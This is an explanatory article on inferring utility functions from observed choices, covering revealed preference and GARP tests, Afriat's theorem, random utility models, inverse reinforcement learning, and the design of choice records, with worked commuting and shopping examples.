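# Recovering utility functions from observed choices: revealed preference and inverse reinforcement learning

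## What it means to recover a utility function from choices

Recovering a utility function means working backwards from someone's choices to a rule that would have produced roughly those choices. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for the options the person prefers. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1930s, mostly with records of shopping and travel. Computer scientists took it up around 2000 to teach machines a task by having them watch someone do it well. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that the two groups arrived at closely related mathematics despite working largely separately.

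A traveller can get to work by bus, which costs €2 and takes 40 minutes, or by taxi, which costs €14 and takes 15. She takes the bus. If fare and time are all that matter to her, and she knew both, then saving 25 minutes was worth at most €12 to her, or €28.80 an hour. Her choice sets no lower limit, so she may value her time at €25 an hour or at nothing. On another morning the taxi company cuts its fare to €7 and she takes the taxi, paying €5 extra to save the same 25 minutes. This choice sets a lower limit of €12 an hour. An observer still does not know how strongly she preferred the bus on the first morning, whether she was short of cash, whether she likes to read on the way, or whether the bus was the better choice for her.

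The options open to her on one occasion make up her menu, and the measured properties of each option, here fare and minutes, are its features. The simplest utility function multiplies each feature by a number, its weight, and adds up the results:

utility = (weight on fare × fare) + (weight on time × minutes)

Both weights are negative because she dislikes paying and waiting. With weights of −1 per euro and −0.3 per minute, the bus has a utility of −14 and the taxi −18.5 on the first morning. On the second, the taxi has the higher utility, at −11.5. This function rationalises both choices, meaning that each time she took the option with the highest utility on the menu. The ratio of the two weights, which economists call the marginal rate of substitution, is the rate at which she trades money for time, here 30 cents per minute saved. Any rate between 20 and 48 cents per minute would rationalise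 the same two choices.

Adding up weighted features is itself a strong assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains that it holds only if the chooser's preferences about one feature do not depend on the level of another. A traveller who minds a long journey only when it is also expensive does not meet this condition.

### Which comparisons of utility numbers mean anything

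Someone who knows only how the traveller ranks her options can assign them any numbers that keep the order. If she prefers the bus to the taxi, their utilities could be 2 and 1, or 1,000 and −5. Utility of this kind is called ordinal. The economist Paul Samuelson defined it in his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970), as a person's being better or worse off, with no number for how much. It therefore makes no sense to say that the bus is twice as good as the taxi. An ordinal scale still requires that the traveller can compare any two options and that her ranking is transitive, meaning that if she puts the bus above the taxi and the taxi above walking, she must put the bus above walking.

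Cardinal utility supports more comparisons, and it can be measured on an interval or a ratio scale. On an interval scale, differences are meaningful. For example, the gap between 41°C and 43°C equals the gap between 27°C and 29°C. On a ratio scale, such as length, ratios are meaningful too, so 12 metres is twice 6. Most attempts to measure preferences cardinally have aimed at an interval scale, and they use lotteries. Suppose the traveller's employer pays all fares and she now likes the taxi best, then the bus, then walking. She is indifferent between a certain bus ride and a lottery with a 70% chance of the taxi and a 30% chance of walking. If she ranks lotteries by their expected utility, and the taxi counts as 1 and walking as 0, the bus must be 0.7. The step from walking to the bus is then more than twice the step from the bus to the taxi. The 0 and 1 are arbitrary, because multiplying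 every utility by the same positive number and adding a constant would leave her choices unchanged. Her choices also don't show how her zero and unit correspond to anyone else's, so two people's utility numbers are not comparable without some further assumption.

Relabelling utilities in a way that preserves the ranking changes their values but not the exchange rates they imply. If we replace a utility function *u* with *g*(*u*), where *g* is any smooth increasing function, the effects of an extra minute and an extra euro are both multiplied by *g*′(*u*). This factor cancels when we divide the first effect by the second, so the traveller's exchange rate remains 30 cents a minute.

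Economists once largely agreed that people made decisions in pursuit of pleasure and that utility was the amount of it. Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should make do with rankings. Since then, economists have started from preferences and used utility functions to represent them numerically, so the numbers don't measure pleasure.

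### Choices with consequences

The commute is over when the traveller arrives. A monthly pass is different. She pays €50 on the first of the month, which looks absurd next to a €2 fare until one counts the free rides that follow. To handle such cases, researchers separate the utility of an action in a situation, before any later consequences count, from the value of everything it leads to. They call the first the reward function, *r*(*s*, *a*), for action *a* in situation *s*. A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, shrinks the next period's reward when the chooser values it now, and in the standard model she tries to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

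*r*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + β*r*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + β²*r*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …

In doing so, she follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. (Economists more often use the word for taxes and regulations; this meaning comes from machine learning.) The observer sees actions and situations, estimates the policy from them, and then tries to work out the reward function.

### Running the problem backwards

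Given the menu, the reward function and the chooser's beliefs about the consequences of each action, anyone with enough computing power can work out the best action. Recovering a utility function means inferring the reward function from the chosen actions, and usually more than one reward function fits. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), give the extreme example of a reward function that is the same for every action. It makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Obermayer and Muckler, in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems* (1965), met the same problem in a study for NASA of what human operators might be optimising. They warned that a suitable criterion can make any control system "optimal", even an unstable one, so they excluded in advance the criteria that no engineer would accept. Every method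 of recovery has to restrict the possible utility functions in a similar way, because without a restriction we learn very little from being told that someone maximises utility.

Even under sensible restrictions the match will be approximate, partly because the observer sees less than the chooser does. In the standard model the best policy is almost always a fixed action for each situation, yet people do different things in situations that look identical. Economists handle this, as Rawat and Rust explain, by adding to the reward a term that the chooser knows and the observer does not, such as rain or a heavy bag. The traveller may then follow a strict rule and still look random to the observer. Models of this kind are called random utility models. Sometimes the observer misses what the chooser learns from the menu itself. In an example from the Stanford entry, a guest stays at a friend's house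 when the alternatives are tea or going home, but leaves when the friend offers tea or cocaine. The guest has learned something about the friend from the new option, and going home has not become more attractive in itself.

People also make mistakes. The economist Daniel McFadden observed in Access Magazine that drivers react more to a parking charge than to their car's depreciation, though both cost them money. Tastes change too, through habit, imitation of others, and even blood sugar, so a function fitted to several years of records may average over tastes the chooser no longer has. In a fitted model, all of this tends to end up in the same error term as randomness, and the choices alone are seldom enough to tell them apart.

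A more basic doubt is whether the weights exist before the choice. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that people assign weights to their reasons while deciding, whereas on the usual view they discover weights that already exist. Some psychologists hold that people construct their overall preferences when asked for them, and that the wording of the question influences the result. If they are right, a fitted weight summarises a pattern in behaviour, and we need more data to find out how far the pattern extends.

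### Choosing and saying

An observer infers a revealed preference from what someone chose when something else was available, and a stated preference from what the person says they want or would choose. Questions can elicit preferences that choices cannot reveal. For example, people prefer some lottery prizes to others but cannot choose which one to win, and nobody can ride a railway that is still under construction. The answers can be treated either as more behaviour, comparable to buying a ticket, or as reports from someone with privileged access to their own mind.

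Researchers disagree about what preferences are. Some economists take them to be only patterns in choice. Mentalists, such as the philosopher Daniel Hausman, hold that preferences are states of mind and that choices depend on beliefs as well. Someone picking a university degree acts on a guess about where it leads, so an observer who misjudges that guess will also misjudge the preference. On a third, functionalist view, a preference is whatever plays the right part in producing behaviour, and it is real if the best theories of that behaviour have to include it. The disagreement matters most for machines and institutions, which mentalists say have no preferences even though their behaviour may fit the same formal pattern. Whichever view is right, recovering preferences in practice seems to require assumptions about beliefs. The bus and taxi calculation, for example, assumed that the traveller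 knew the fares.

### What the recovered function was for

Samuelson, who started the economic side of the subject in 1938, wanted to test utility theory, which was then close to circular. Its defenders argued that people must have maximised their satisfaction, or they would have acted differently, which Samuelson summarised as "people do what they do". He looked for statements about prices and quantities that the facts could refute, and he found one while arguing with a teacher about index numbers. No single ranking of baskets can explain two shopping trips if, on each trip, the shopper could have bought the other trip's basket for less than she spent. Afriat (1964), in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, a discussion paper published in a journal in 1967, covered any finite number of trips. Polisson and Renou (2016), in *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal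 Darkness'*, credit Afriat with the first necessary and sufficient conditions for a utility function to fit such data. Economists now usually state the condition as the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which rules out certain cycles of revealed preference.

McFadden wanted to forecast travellers' choices. Around 1970 transport planners relied on "gravity" models, which predicted the flow of travellers between two zones of a city from the size of the zones and the travel time between them. These models were little help in predicting the effects of rerouting a bus line or building a new railway. In 1973 McFadden published an alternative that modelled individual travellers choosing among options with measured features. John Rust extended the approach in 1987 to choices that unfold over time. Models of preferences appeal to governments because they can be used to predict the effects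 of policies nobody has tried. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars very heavily and with little variation, so past data give almost no direct evidence of what a lower tax would do. Economists there estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and simulated alternatives. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol could leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

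Engineers came to the problem through control theory. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked which criteria make a given control law optimal. He hoped to learn what all optimal control laws have in common, not to train machines. Obermayer and Muckler describe a more practical problem from the same period. Designers could compute the best controller for any criterion but did not know which criterion they wanted, so they kept trying new ones until the result looked good. Roboticists later had the same difficulty writing down a reward for wiping a table or scrambling an egg. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell instead proposed extracting the reward function from observed good behaviour, either to teach a machine a skill or to find out what a natural system optimises. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted route preferences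 to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

### Predicting, explaining and advising

A utility function that predicts choices well may still explain them wrongly or lead to bad advice. The traveller might have taken the bus on the first morning because she thought the taxi would cost €30. An analyst who uses the true fare of €14 would then infer that she values her time at no more than €28.80 an hour, and would keep predicting the bus correctly for as long as she misjudged the fare. As an explanation, this would be wrong. She believed she was refusing to pay an extra €28 to save 25 minutes, which is compatible with any value up to €67.20 an hour. The function could be worse as a basis for advice. If she values her time at €40 an hour, saving 25 minutes was worth nearly €17 to her and the taxi cost only €12 more, but an adviser who trusted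 the fitted function would have kept her on the bus.

Something similar happened to McFadden, although no advice was involved. Before San Francisco's BART railway opened, his team forecast that it would carry 6.3% of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15%. In 1975 the actual figure was 6.2%. Yet McFadden wrote in Access Magazine that the team had been partly "right for the wrong reasons" because it had overestimated both how far people would walk to public transport and how many would still take the bus. By chance, these errors had little effect on the total, but the same model would have misled a planner deciding whether stations needed car parks.

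A wrong explanation of an expert's choices may not matter if a machine only has to do the task well. Abbeel and Ng showed in 2004 that an algorithm can perform almost as well as an expert, by the expert's own standard, even if it never recovers the expert's reward function. Ramachandran and Amir accordingly treat learning to act like an expert and learning the rewards for their own sake as separate tasks. The explanation starts to matter when the environment changes, because decision rules shift with taxes, prices and technology, and a rule copied from the old environment can fail in the new one. Cao and colleagues argue that any reward that reproduces the old behaviour is enough for imitation, but that valid predictions in a new environment may require the actual reward.

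Advice requires the further assumption that people are better off when they get what they prefer. Few philosophers accept this for every preference, since some preferences rest on false beliefs and some defeat the person's own ends. A common fix is to count only the preferences someone would have after calm reflection with full information, but those are hard to infer from what the person does now. People also have preferences about things beyond their own good, such as other people, justice, promises and traditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that one cannot tie preference closely to both choice and welfare. For example, if a traveller takes the bus to cut her emissions, a utility function that includes only fare and travel time will make it look as if she places a low value on her time.

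## Recording choices so that preferences can be inferred from them

If a traveller takes a slower bus to cut her emissions but researchers don't record emissions, she seems to put a low value on her time. Fitting a model cannot make up for a missing feature, price or option, so much of what researchers can learn depends on what they record at the start.

### Three kinds of record

| Record | What to write down each time | What it allows |
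|---|---|---|
| Purchases under a budget | The price of every good, bought or not, and the quantities bought | Testing with GARP whether any utility function fits |
| Picks from a menu | Every option, the features of each, and the one picked | Fitting weights with a random utility model |
| Sequences of actions | Each situation, the actions open in it, the action taken and the situation that followed | Fitting a reward function by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) |

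A record of a shopping trip doesn't need to list the shopper's options, because prices and total spending imply them. Suppose a shopper spends €20 on three bags of coffee at €4 each and four boxes of tea at €2 each. Four bags and two boxes would have cost the same, so she presumably likes that basket no better than her own. Economists typically read this as a weak preference (*Revealed Convex Preference*, 2026), since she may be indifferent between the two baskets. The data can come from laboratory experiments or shop scanners, and *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) uses both. A receipt omits the prices of goods the shopper didn't buy, so the researcher has to get those from the shop.

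When the options are separate things, such as a bus and a taxi, the record must list every option the person could have chosen. Recording each option's features as well lets the analyst predict choices among new options. From the choices alone, the analyst could estimate one utility for the bus and another for the taxi, but not one for a railway that has yet to open.

A sequence is a list of situations and actions, such as a traveller's daily trips and the days left on her monthly pass. The observer also needs to know what each action led to, since a pass pays off only later. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* sets out the inference in one line:

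*p*(*U* | record) ∝ *p*(*U*) × the product of π(*s*, *a* | *U*) over all recorded pairs (*s*, *a*)

Here *p*(*U*) is how plausible the utility function *U* seemed before the actions were observed, and π(*s*, *a* | *U*) is the probability that someone with that function would take action *a* in situation *s*. The more probable a function makes the recorded actions, compared with other functions, the more credible it becomes.

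### The options the chooser turned down

Alice orders a boxed lunch with an aubergine sandwich and a cookie. If no other box had aubergine, she may be very fond of it. If no other box had a cookie either, she may have put up with the aubergine to get the cookie. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) opens with this example and then tests whether people reason about such choices as the formula above implies. Its model adds up the utilities of the things in each option and assumes that people usually choose the option with the higher total.

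When someone ends up with a particular sweet, how much an observer can infer about its value to her depends on what else she took and what she could have taken instead. Suppose each sweet is worth either 1 or 2 to her, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, so that the observer's initial estimate for sweet X is 1.40. If she takes X when the alternative is A, the estimate rises to 1.51. If B is also available, it rises to 1.56. If she takes a bag containing X and A instead of a bag containing only B, it rises to only 1.45, because she might have wanted A or just more sweets. If both bags contain X, the estimate stays at 1.40.

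In the first experiment, 85 students each received 47 cards showing choices that other people had supposedly made. About half of the students saw choices between bags of sweets, and the rest saw choices between sets of electric shocks. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for X, or a tolerance of it in the case of shocks. Their average ranking matched the model's with a rank correlation of 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks, where 1 is a perfect match. A simpler version of the model, based only on how likely the choice would be if the chooser liked X best, correlated negatively with the students' ranking for sweets, at −0.51. It ignored how likely the choice would have been anyway, such as when someone has only one bag to choose from and will take X whether she likes it or not.

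People might instead use rules of thumb, such as counting the rejected bags. Jern and colleagues tested this with a statistical model that combined ten such rules, fitting the rules' weights to some of the cards. On other cards, the rule-based model averaged 0.77 for sweets, compared with 0.98 for their own model, which they had not fitted at all. The results for shocks were less clear-cut, because a single rule outperformed their own model for 21 of 39 students.

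A second experiment asked 160 people online which of two choosers liked X more. In one comparison, the first chooser had taken X and A together and passed up two bags of two sweets each, while the second had taken X alone and passed up two single sweets. Two older rules conflicted here. One favoured the first chooser, who had rejected more, and the other favoured the second, whose chosen bag held nothing but X. Participants leaned towards the second, as the model predicted. The choosers were imaginary, so neither experiment could check whether the inferences matched anyone's actual preferences. Both do support the practical point that recording only what people took loses much of the evidence about what they prefer.

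### What the chooser knew

A complete record of the menu can still mislead if the chooser saw only part of the menu. An online shop might show laptop prices in its search results but put delivery times on each laptop's page. Shoppers who never open those pages cannot respond to delivery times. The usual analysis compares how strongly sales respond to each feature, so it will tend to underestimate how much people care about fast delivery.

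Abaluck, Compiani and Zhang (2026), in *A Method to Estimate Discrete Choice Models that is Robust to Consumer Search*, found conditions under which the choices alone are enough to correct this. They assume that shoppers first open the pages of the laptops that look best in the search results, so anyone who checks one laptop also checks every laptop that looked better to her. If a shopper has opened the page of the laptop with the fastest delivery but would prefer another laptop despite its slower delivery, that other laptop must have looked better to her in the search results, so she has opened its page too. She therefore picks the laptop she would have picked with full information. Shoppers who haven't opened the fastest-delivery laptop's page can't react to its delivery time, so any response to that delivery time must come from people who choose as if fully informed. The method recovers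 the exchange rate from how this response varies, using a ratio of second derivatives of the choice probabilities where the usual method uses first derivatives.

In the first of two tests described in Chicago Booth Review's *How to Decipher What Online Shoppers Value* (2026), 196 people made 20 choices, each from three e-books with random prices between $11 and $15 and random discounts. They could see the discounts in five of the choices, but in the other 15 they had to spend part of a $15 credit to see them. A dollar off should matter as much as a dollar on the price, and it did when the discounts were visible. When people had to pay to see the discounts, they responded less to them than to the prices, often because they had not looked. From these choices, Abaluck and colleagues successfully forecast how people would respond on average once informed.

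The second test used hotel bookings by more than 54,000 Expedia customers in 2012 and 2013. Expedia showed prices, star ratings and review scores in its search results, but customers needed an extra click to see a hotel's location. The method identified location as the hidden feature and found that customers valued it more than a standard analysis suggested.

The method needs a lot of data and at least one feature that everyone knew about before searching. Its main version also assumes that everyone puts the same weight on a given feature, so it would work poorly for a feature that some people like and others avoid. A shop that logs which pages each customer opened could probably drop some of these assumptions, which is a good reason to record what was on the screen as well as what was on sale.

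### Forced choices and indecision

If a survey offers only the bus and the taxi, a traveller who does not know which she prefers will still tick one, and her answer will look the same as a real preference. She might be indifferent, meaning that she finds them equally good, or she might be unable to rank them, in which case economists call her preferences incomplete. A single utility function cannot represent incomplete preferences, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A small discount on the taxi can help to tell the cases apart, since it will lead her to choose the taxi if she is indifferent but may leave her still unable to choose if she cannot compare the two.

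Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, measured indecision by giving people a reason to admit it. They asked 639 people to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For example, one gamble paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise, and another paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. People could prefer either gamble, rank them equally or say "I don't know". An algorithm trained on their answers would later choose between two new gambles for them. It ignored every "I don't know", so guessing could only make its choice worse. Everyone also answered the same 50 questions in the usual format, where they had to pick a gamble.

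When people could answer that they did not know which option they preferred, 39% did so at least once, but such answers made up only about 3% of all comparisons. In a separate test with 200 new participants, Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the payoffs and made others hard to work out, and the share of people who gave this answer at least once rose to 76%. Even when people knew the exact odds, 37% still reported indecision, so uncertainty about the odds was not the main cause. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that people were mostly unsure of their own attitude to risk.

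The much higher figure of 98% also includes people who changed their minds. In 14% of the cases where someone had stated a firm preference, the same person picked the other gamble when forced to choose. Counting each reversal as hidden indecision makes nearly everyone indecisive, but ordinary carelessness could produce the same result. A typical participant stated more than 40 firm preferences, and at a rate of 14% almost anyone would reverse at least one. Stronger evidence of indecision is that the reversals clustered on the questions to which other people answered "I don't know", with correlations of about 0.8. But this pattern would also fit people who choose partly at random and are least consistent when the gambles are almost equally attractive, and Nielsen and Rigotti accept that they cannot rule this out.

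Forcing people to choose also made them less consistent. They broke transitivity in 4.0% of the forced choices, compared with 1.7% of the firm preferences they stated when they could decline to answer.

Indecision was more common between gambles that were very unlike each other. One person had a similar experience when assigning point values to a list of personal wants. This person imagined owning one thing and being offered another in exchange, then the reverse, and very often refused both swaps. Comparing wants was fairly easy within one area of life but usually not across different areas. The person settled on vague numbers anyway and two months later judged them completely wrong. This is one person's experience, and a reluctance to give up what one already has would also produce two refusals. But life's larger decisions are often between very different things, so laboratory gambles, which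 differ only in amounts of money, may make people look more decided than they are.

Allowing for indecision makes the analysis harder. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Cajueiro and Ribeiro, 2025) shows that testing whether choices fit an incomplete preference is computationally hard and may take infinitely many observations. Aggregate choices can still provide some information about such preferences. *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (Beresteanu and Rigotti, 2025) gives each option an upper and a lower utility, derives limits on both from aggregate choices, and applies this method to the 2018 elections in Ohio. In a survey, adding an "I don't know" button is much easier than inferring indecision from choices.

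### Designing the choices

Features have to vary independently of one another. If every option that saves ten minutes also costs €4 more, a traveller's choices can show only whether she values a minute at more or less than 40 cents. Such pairings are common in everyday data and can bias fitted weights. Experimenters avoid them by setting features at random, as Abaluck and colleagues did with prices and discounts.

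The choices should also have real consequences, since people lose nothing by answering a hypothetical question wrongly. Paying for every answer would be expensive, so experimenters often pay for one chosen at random. Nielsen and Rigotti gave each participant a one-in-ten chance of a bonus that depended on one randomly drawn decision. Participants didn't know which decision would be drawn, so they had some reason to take all of them seriously.

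Researchers need to measure a person's feelings about every option before she chooses. Someone who has just paid €14 for a taxi has a motive to see the bus as unpleasant. If researchers ask her only afterwards, her rating of the bus may be a result of the choice, but they will fit the utility function as if it were a cause.

The number of options on each menu also matters. According to *When it comes to predicting people's preferences* (Nadis, 2026), researchers have relied largely on pairwise comparisons since the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's work in the 1920s. Companies also use them to train language models on human ratings. But pairwise choices can't always show how people would choose among three options. Suppose a city has buses and taxis, is considering a tram, and finds that commuters split evenly over every pair of the three. If tastes for the three are unrelated, each will get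 a third of commuters. But if people who like buses also like trams, half the commuters may rank the taxi first and the other half rank it last. The taxi will then keep its half, and the bus and tram will get a quarter each. The pairwise figures are the same in both cases, so they cannot show whether the tram would take riders from both taxis and buses or only from buses.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that this problem is general. The paper assumes that utilities follow a joint normal distribution, whose correlations describe which tastes go together. For three or more options, infinitely many such distributions produce the same pairwise percentages. For example, when all the options have the same average utility, every pair splits 50:50 whatever the correlations are. Rankings of three options do determine the average utilities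 and the correlations, apart from the arbitrary zero and unit of the utility scale.

Researchers can combine answers to questions with two and three options instead of asking people for full rankings. For example, the share of people who rank the tram above the bus and the bus above the taxi equals the share who pick the bus over the taxi, minus the share who pick the bus when all three are on offer. Researchers don't need to ask about every possible trio, because the number required grows roughly with the square of the number of options instead of the cube. The proof concerns pairwise answers pooled across people. If one person compares all three pairs and her tastes don't change in the meantime, her answers give her ranking of the three, so it is worth recording who gave each answer.

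## Testing whether any utility function fits, exactly or nearly

Before estimating any weights, an analyst can check whether some utility function fits the choices. The usual test uses purchases under a budget. Suppose a shopper spends €10 on apples and pears on each of three trips. The table shows what each of her three baskets would have cost on each trip, with the one she bought that day in bold.

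| | Basket 1: 4 kg apples, 2 kg pears | Basket 2: 5 kg of each | Basket 3: 2 kg apples, 4 kg pears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip 1: apples €2 per kg, pears €1 | **€10** | €15 | €8 |
| Trip 2: apples €1, pears €1 | €6 | **€10** | €6 |
| Trip 3: apples €1, pears €2 | €8 | €15 | **€10** |

On trip 2 she could have had basket 1 for €6 but spent €10 on basket 2, so she presumably prefers basket 2. To put this generally, let *p*ₜ be the prices on trip *t* and *x*ₜ the basket she bought, so that *p*ₜ·*x*ₛ is the cost of basket *s* at trip *t*'s prices. Her choice directly reveals a preference for *x*ₜ over *x*ₛ if

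*p*ₜ·*x*ₛ ≤ *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ

The preference is strict if basket *s* would have cost less, because she could have bought it and spent the change on more fruit. This assumes she always prefers more to less. The same assumption rules out a constant utility function, which would fit any record.

Direct comparisons link up into chains. If she reveals a preference for A over B on one trip and for B over C on another, then by transitivity she prefers A to C, even if she never had the chance to choose between them. GARP is the following condition:

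if a chain of revealed preferences leads from *x*ₜ to *x*ₛ, then *p*ₛ·*x*ₜ ≥ *p*ₛ·*x*ₛ

If she likes basket *t* at least as much as basket *s*, then basket *t* cannot have been cheaper than basket *s* on the trip when she bought basket *s*. Trips 1 and 2 meet this condition, because her choice on trip 2 ranks basket 2 above basket 1, and on trip 1 basket 2 would have cost €15, more than she spent.

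### From consistent choices to a utility function

By Afriat's theorem, a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function that rises with every good rationalises it. The link between the two is a set of inequalities. For each trip the analyst looks for a utility *u*ₜ and a positive multiplier λₜ such that, for every pair of trips,

*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + λₜ(*p*ₜ·*x*ₛ − *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ)

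If the utility function is smooth, the multiplier is the extra utility that one more euro would have brought her on trip *t*. The right-hand side is then a ceiling on the utility of basket *s*, equal to the utility of basket *t* plus the value of the extra money that basket *s* would have cost. If basket *s* would have cost less, the bracket is negative and the ceiling is below *u*ₜ.

For trips 1 and 2, set both multipliers to 1 and *u*₁ to 0. Trip 1 gives *u*₂ ≤ 0 + (15 − 10), so *u*₂ is at most 5. Trip 2 gives 0 ≤ *u*₂ + (6 − 10), so *u*₂ is at least 4. Any number from 4 to 5 will do. The analyst can then build a utility function for all baskets, including those she never bought, by taking the lowest ceiling that any trip places on them:

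*U*(*x*) = the smallest value, over all trips *t*, of *u*ₜ + λₜ(*p*ₜ·*x* − *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ)

For *a* kilos of apples and *b* kilos of pears, this is the smaller of 2*a* + *b* − 10 and *a* + *b* − 10 + *u*₂. If *u*₂ is 4, a basket of 5 kg of apples and 2 kg of pears has utility 1, and a basket of 4 kg of apples and 3.5 kg of pears has utility 1.5, so she prefers the second basket. If *u*₂ is 5, the utilities are 2 and 1.5, so she prefers the first. Both functions rationalise her choices on the two trips, but between 4 and 5 kg of apples, an extra kilo of apples is worth 1 kg of pears when *u*₂ is 4 and 2 kg when it is 5. Other multipliers would give more functions.

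Two parts of the proof are short. First, if she maximises a utility function, utility can never rise along a chain of revealed preferences, so a chain that includes a strict preference cannot return to its starting point. Second, the constructed function fits her choices. On trip *t*, every affordable basket makes trip *t*'s bracket zero or negative, so its utility is at most *u*ₜ. The inequalities guarantee that the basket she bought has a utility of exactly *u*ₜ, so no affordable basket has a higher utility.

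The harder part is to show that the inequalities have a solution whenever GARP holds. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) gives a compact argument for records without exact ties in cost. At least one basket must have cost less than every other basket at the prices on the trip when she bought it. Otherwise, one could keep stepping from each basket to another she could have afforded instead, and would eventually return to a basket already visited, completing a cycle that GARP forbids. One can set that cheapest basket aside, solve the inequalities for the rest, and then bring it back with a utility low enough to respect the ceilings from the other trips and a multiplier large enough to lift its own ceilings above the other baskets' utilities.

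Here that basket is basket 1. If we set *u*₂ = 0 and λ₂ = 1, trip 2 caps the utility of basket 1 at −4, so we can set *u*₁ = −4. Trip 1 caps the utility of basket 2 at −4 + 5λ₁, which is at least 0 when λ₁ is at least 0.8. Adding 4 to both utilities gives the earlier solution of 0 and 4.

The constructed function is always continuous and concave, which means roughly that the shopper never likes a mixture of two baskets less than the worse of the two. If some utility function that rises with every good fits a finite record of this kind, a concave one does too, so we cannot tell from the record that her true tastes are not concave. Checking a record is also quick. For 25 purchases, a computer can either solve about 600 linear inequalities in 50 unknowns or search directly for cycles.

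### Measuring how far choices are from consistent

On trip 3, she buys basket 3 for €10 when basket 1 would have cost €8, although on trip 1 she bought basket 1 for €10 when basket 3 would have cost €8. The inequalities now require *u*₃ to be at least 2λ₁ below *u*₁ and *u*₁ to be at least 2λ₃ below *u*₃, which is impossible with positive multipliers.

A single slip is enough to fail GARP, so researchers also measure how badly a record fails. The usual measure is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). The analyst multiplies every budget by a number *e* between 0 and 1 and counts her choice of basket *t* as revealing a preference over basket *s* only if

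*p*ₜ·*x*ₛ ≤ *e* × *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ

Lowering *e* removes comparisons, starting with the closest. The CCEI is the highest *e* up to which the remaining comparisons satisfy GARP. On trips 1 and 3, the basket she turned down would have cost 80% of what she spent, so the cycle lasts until *e* falls to 0.8, which is the CCEI.

The Houtman–Maks score is the largest number of choices that are consistent with one another. Dropping either trip 1 or trip 3 removes the cycle, so the score is 2 out of 3. The money pump index measures how much a trader could earn from a shopper's inconsistency. The trader could buy basket 3 for €8 at trip 1's prices and basket 1 for €8 at trip 3's prices, then sell her each basket for €10 on the trip when she chose it. The €4 profit divided by the €20 she spends gives an index of 0.2 for the cycle.

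These indices can rank people differently. The CCEI depends on the worst violation, so one large mistake among a hundred choices can lower it more than dozens of small ones. The Houtman–Maks score ignores the size of a mistake, so a choice that wastes a cent counts as much as one that wastes half the budget. It is also hard to compute for long records. The economist Hal Varian proposed shrinking each budget by its own factor. For the three trips, cutting only trip 1's budget by just over 20% removes the cycle, so the average factor is about 0.93. The minimal cost index adds up the money at stake in the cheapest set of comparisons the analyst could ignore to restore consistency. Here that is €2 out of €30, or 0.07.

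The CCEI can also equal 1 when GARP fails. Suppose that on trip 3 she had instead spent €11 on 3 kg of apples and 4 kg of pears. At trip 1's prices this basket would have cost €10, exactly what she paid for basket 1, so her choice on trip 1 reveals a weak preference for basket 1. On trip 3 she turned down basket 1 when it cost €8, which reveals a strict preference the other way, so GARP fails. But any *e* below 1, even 0.999, removes the tied comparison and breaks the cycle, so the CCEI is 1. The money pump index is still positive, at €3 out of €21, or 0.14.

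*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proves that such ties have zero probability under certain conditions, mainly that the experimenter draws prices at random from a continuous range. The money pump index avoids the problem altogether, but a tiny change in a basket can make it jump. Andrews also notes that Federico Echenique has raised broader objections to how researchers interpret the CCEI.

### How easy the test is to pass

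A shopper may pass because she is consistent or because she had little chance to fail at the prices she faced. On trip 2, for example, she could afford everything she could afford on trip 1, so she could have violated GARP only by buying nothing but pears on trip 2. Her pass on those two trips is almost no evidence that she is consistent. Trip 3 was a real test because its budget line crosses trip 1's. Given her first two choices, she would fail if she bought 3⅓ kg of apples or less on trip 3, and those choices make up a third of the budget line.

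In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed measuring a test's power as the share of simulated shoppers who violate GARP when they choose at random from the same budget lines. A shopper who picked a random point on trip 3's line would fail one time in three, so passing would be only weak evidence that a shopper maximises any utility function.

The problem grows with the number of goods. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give an example with two budget lines that cross. To violate GARP, a shopper must choose from the part of each line that lies inside the other budget, and 18% of possible pairs of choices meet this condition. Adding a third good cuts the figure to about 5%. They prove that, for a fixed number of shopping trips, the share of possible choices that violate GARP falls exponentially towards zero as the number of goods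 rises, provided that relative prices keep varying and do not become extreme.

In a cycle, each basket must have been affordable on the trip before it in the cycle. The changes in each good's price cancel out over a full cycle, so in at least one of these comparisons, prices were higher on average, relative to the budget, on the trip when she turned a basket down than on the trip when she bought it. She could have afforded that basket at the higher prices only if it leaned heavily towards goods that were unusually cheap when she turned it down. Someone who spreads spending at random over many goods will rarely lean that far in one direction, so cycles are rare even though choosing among more goods is harder.

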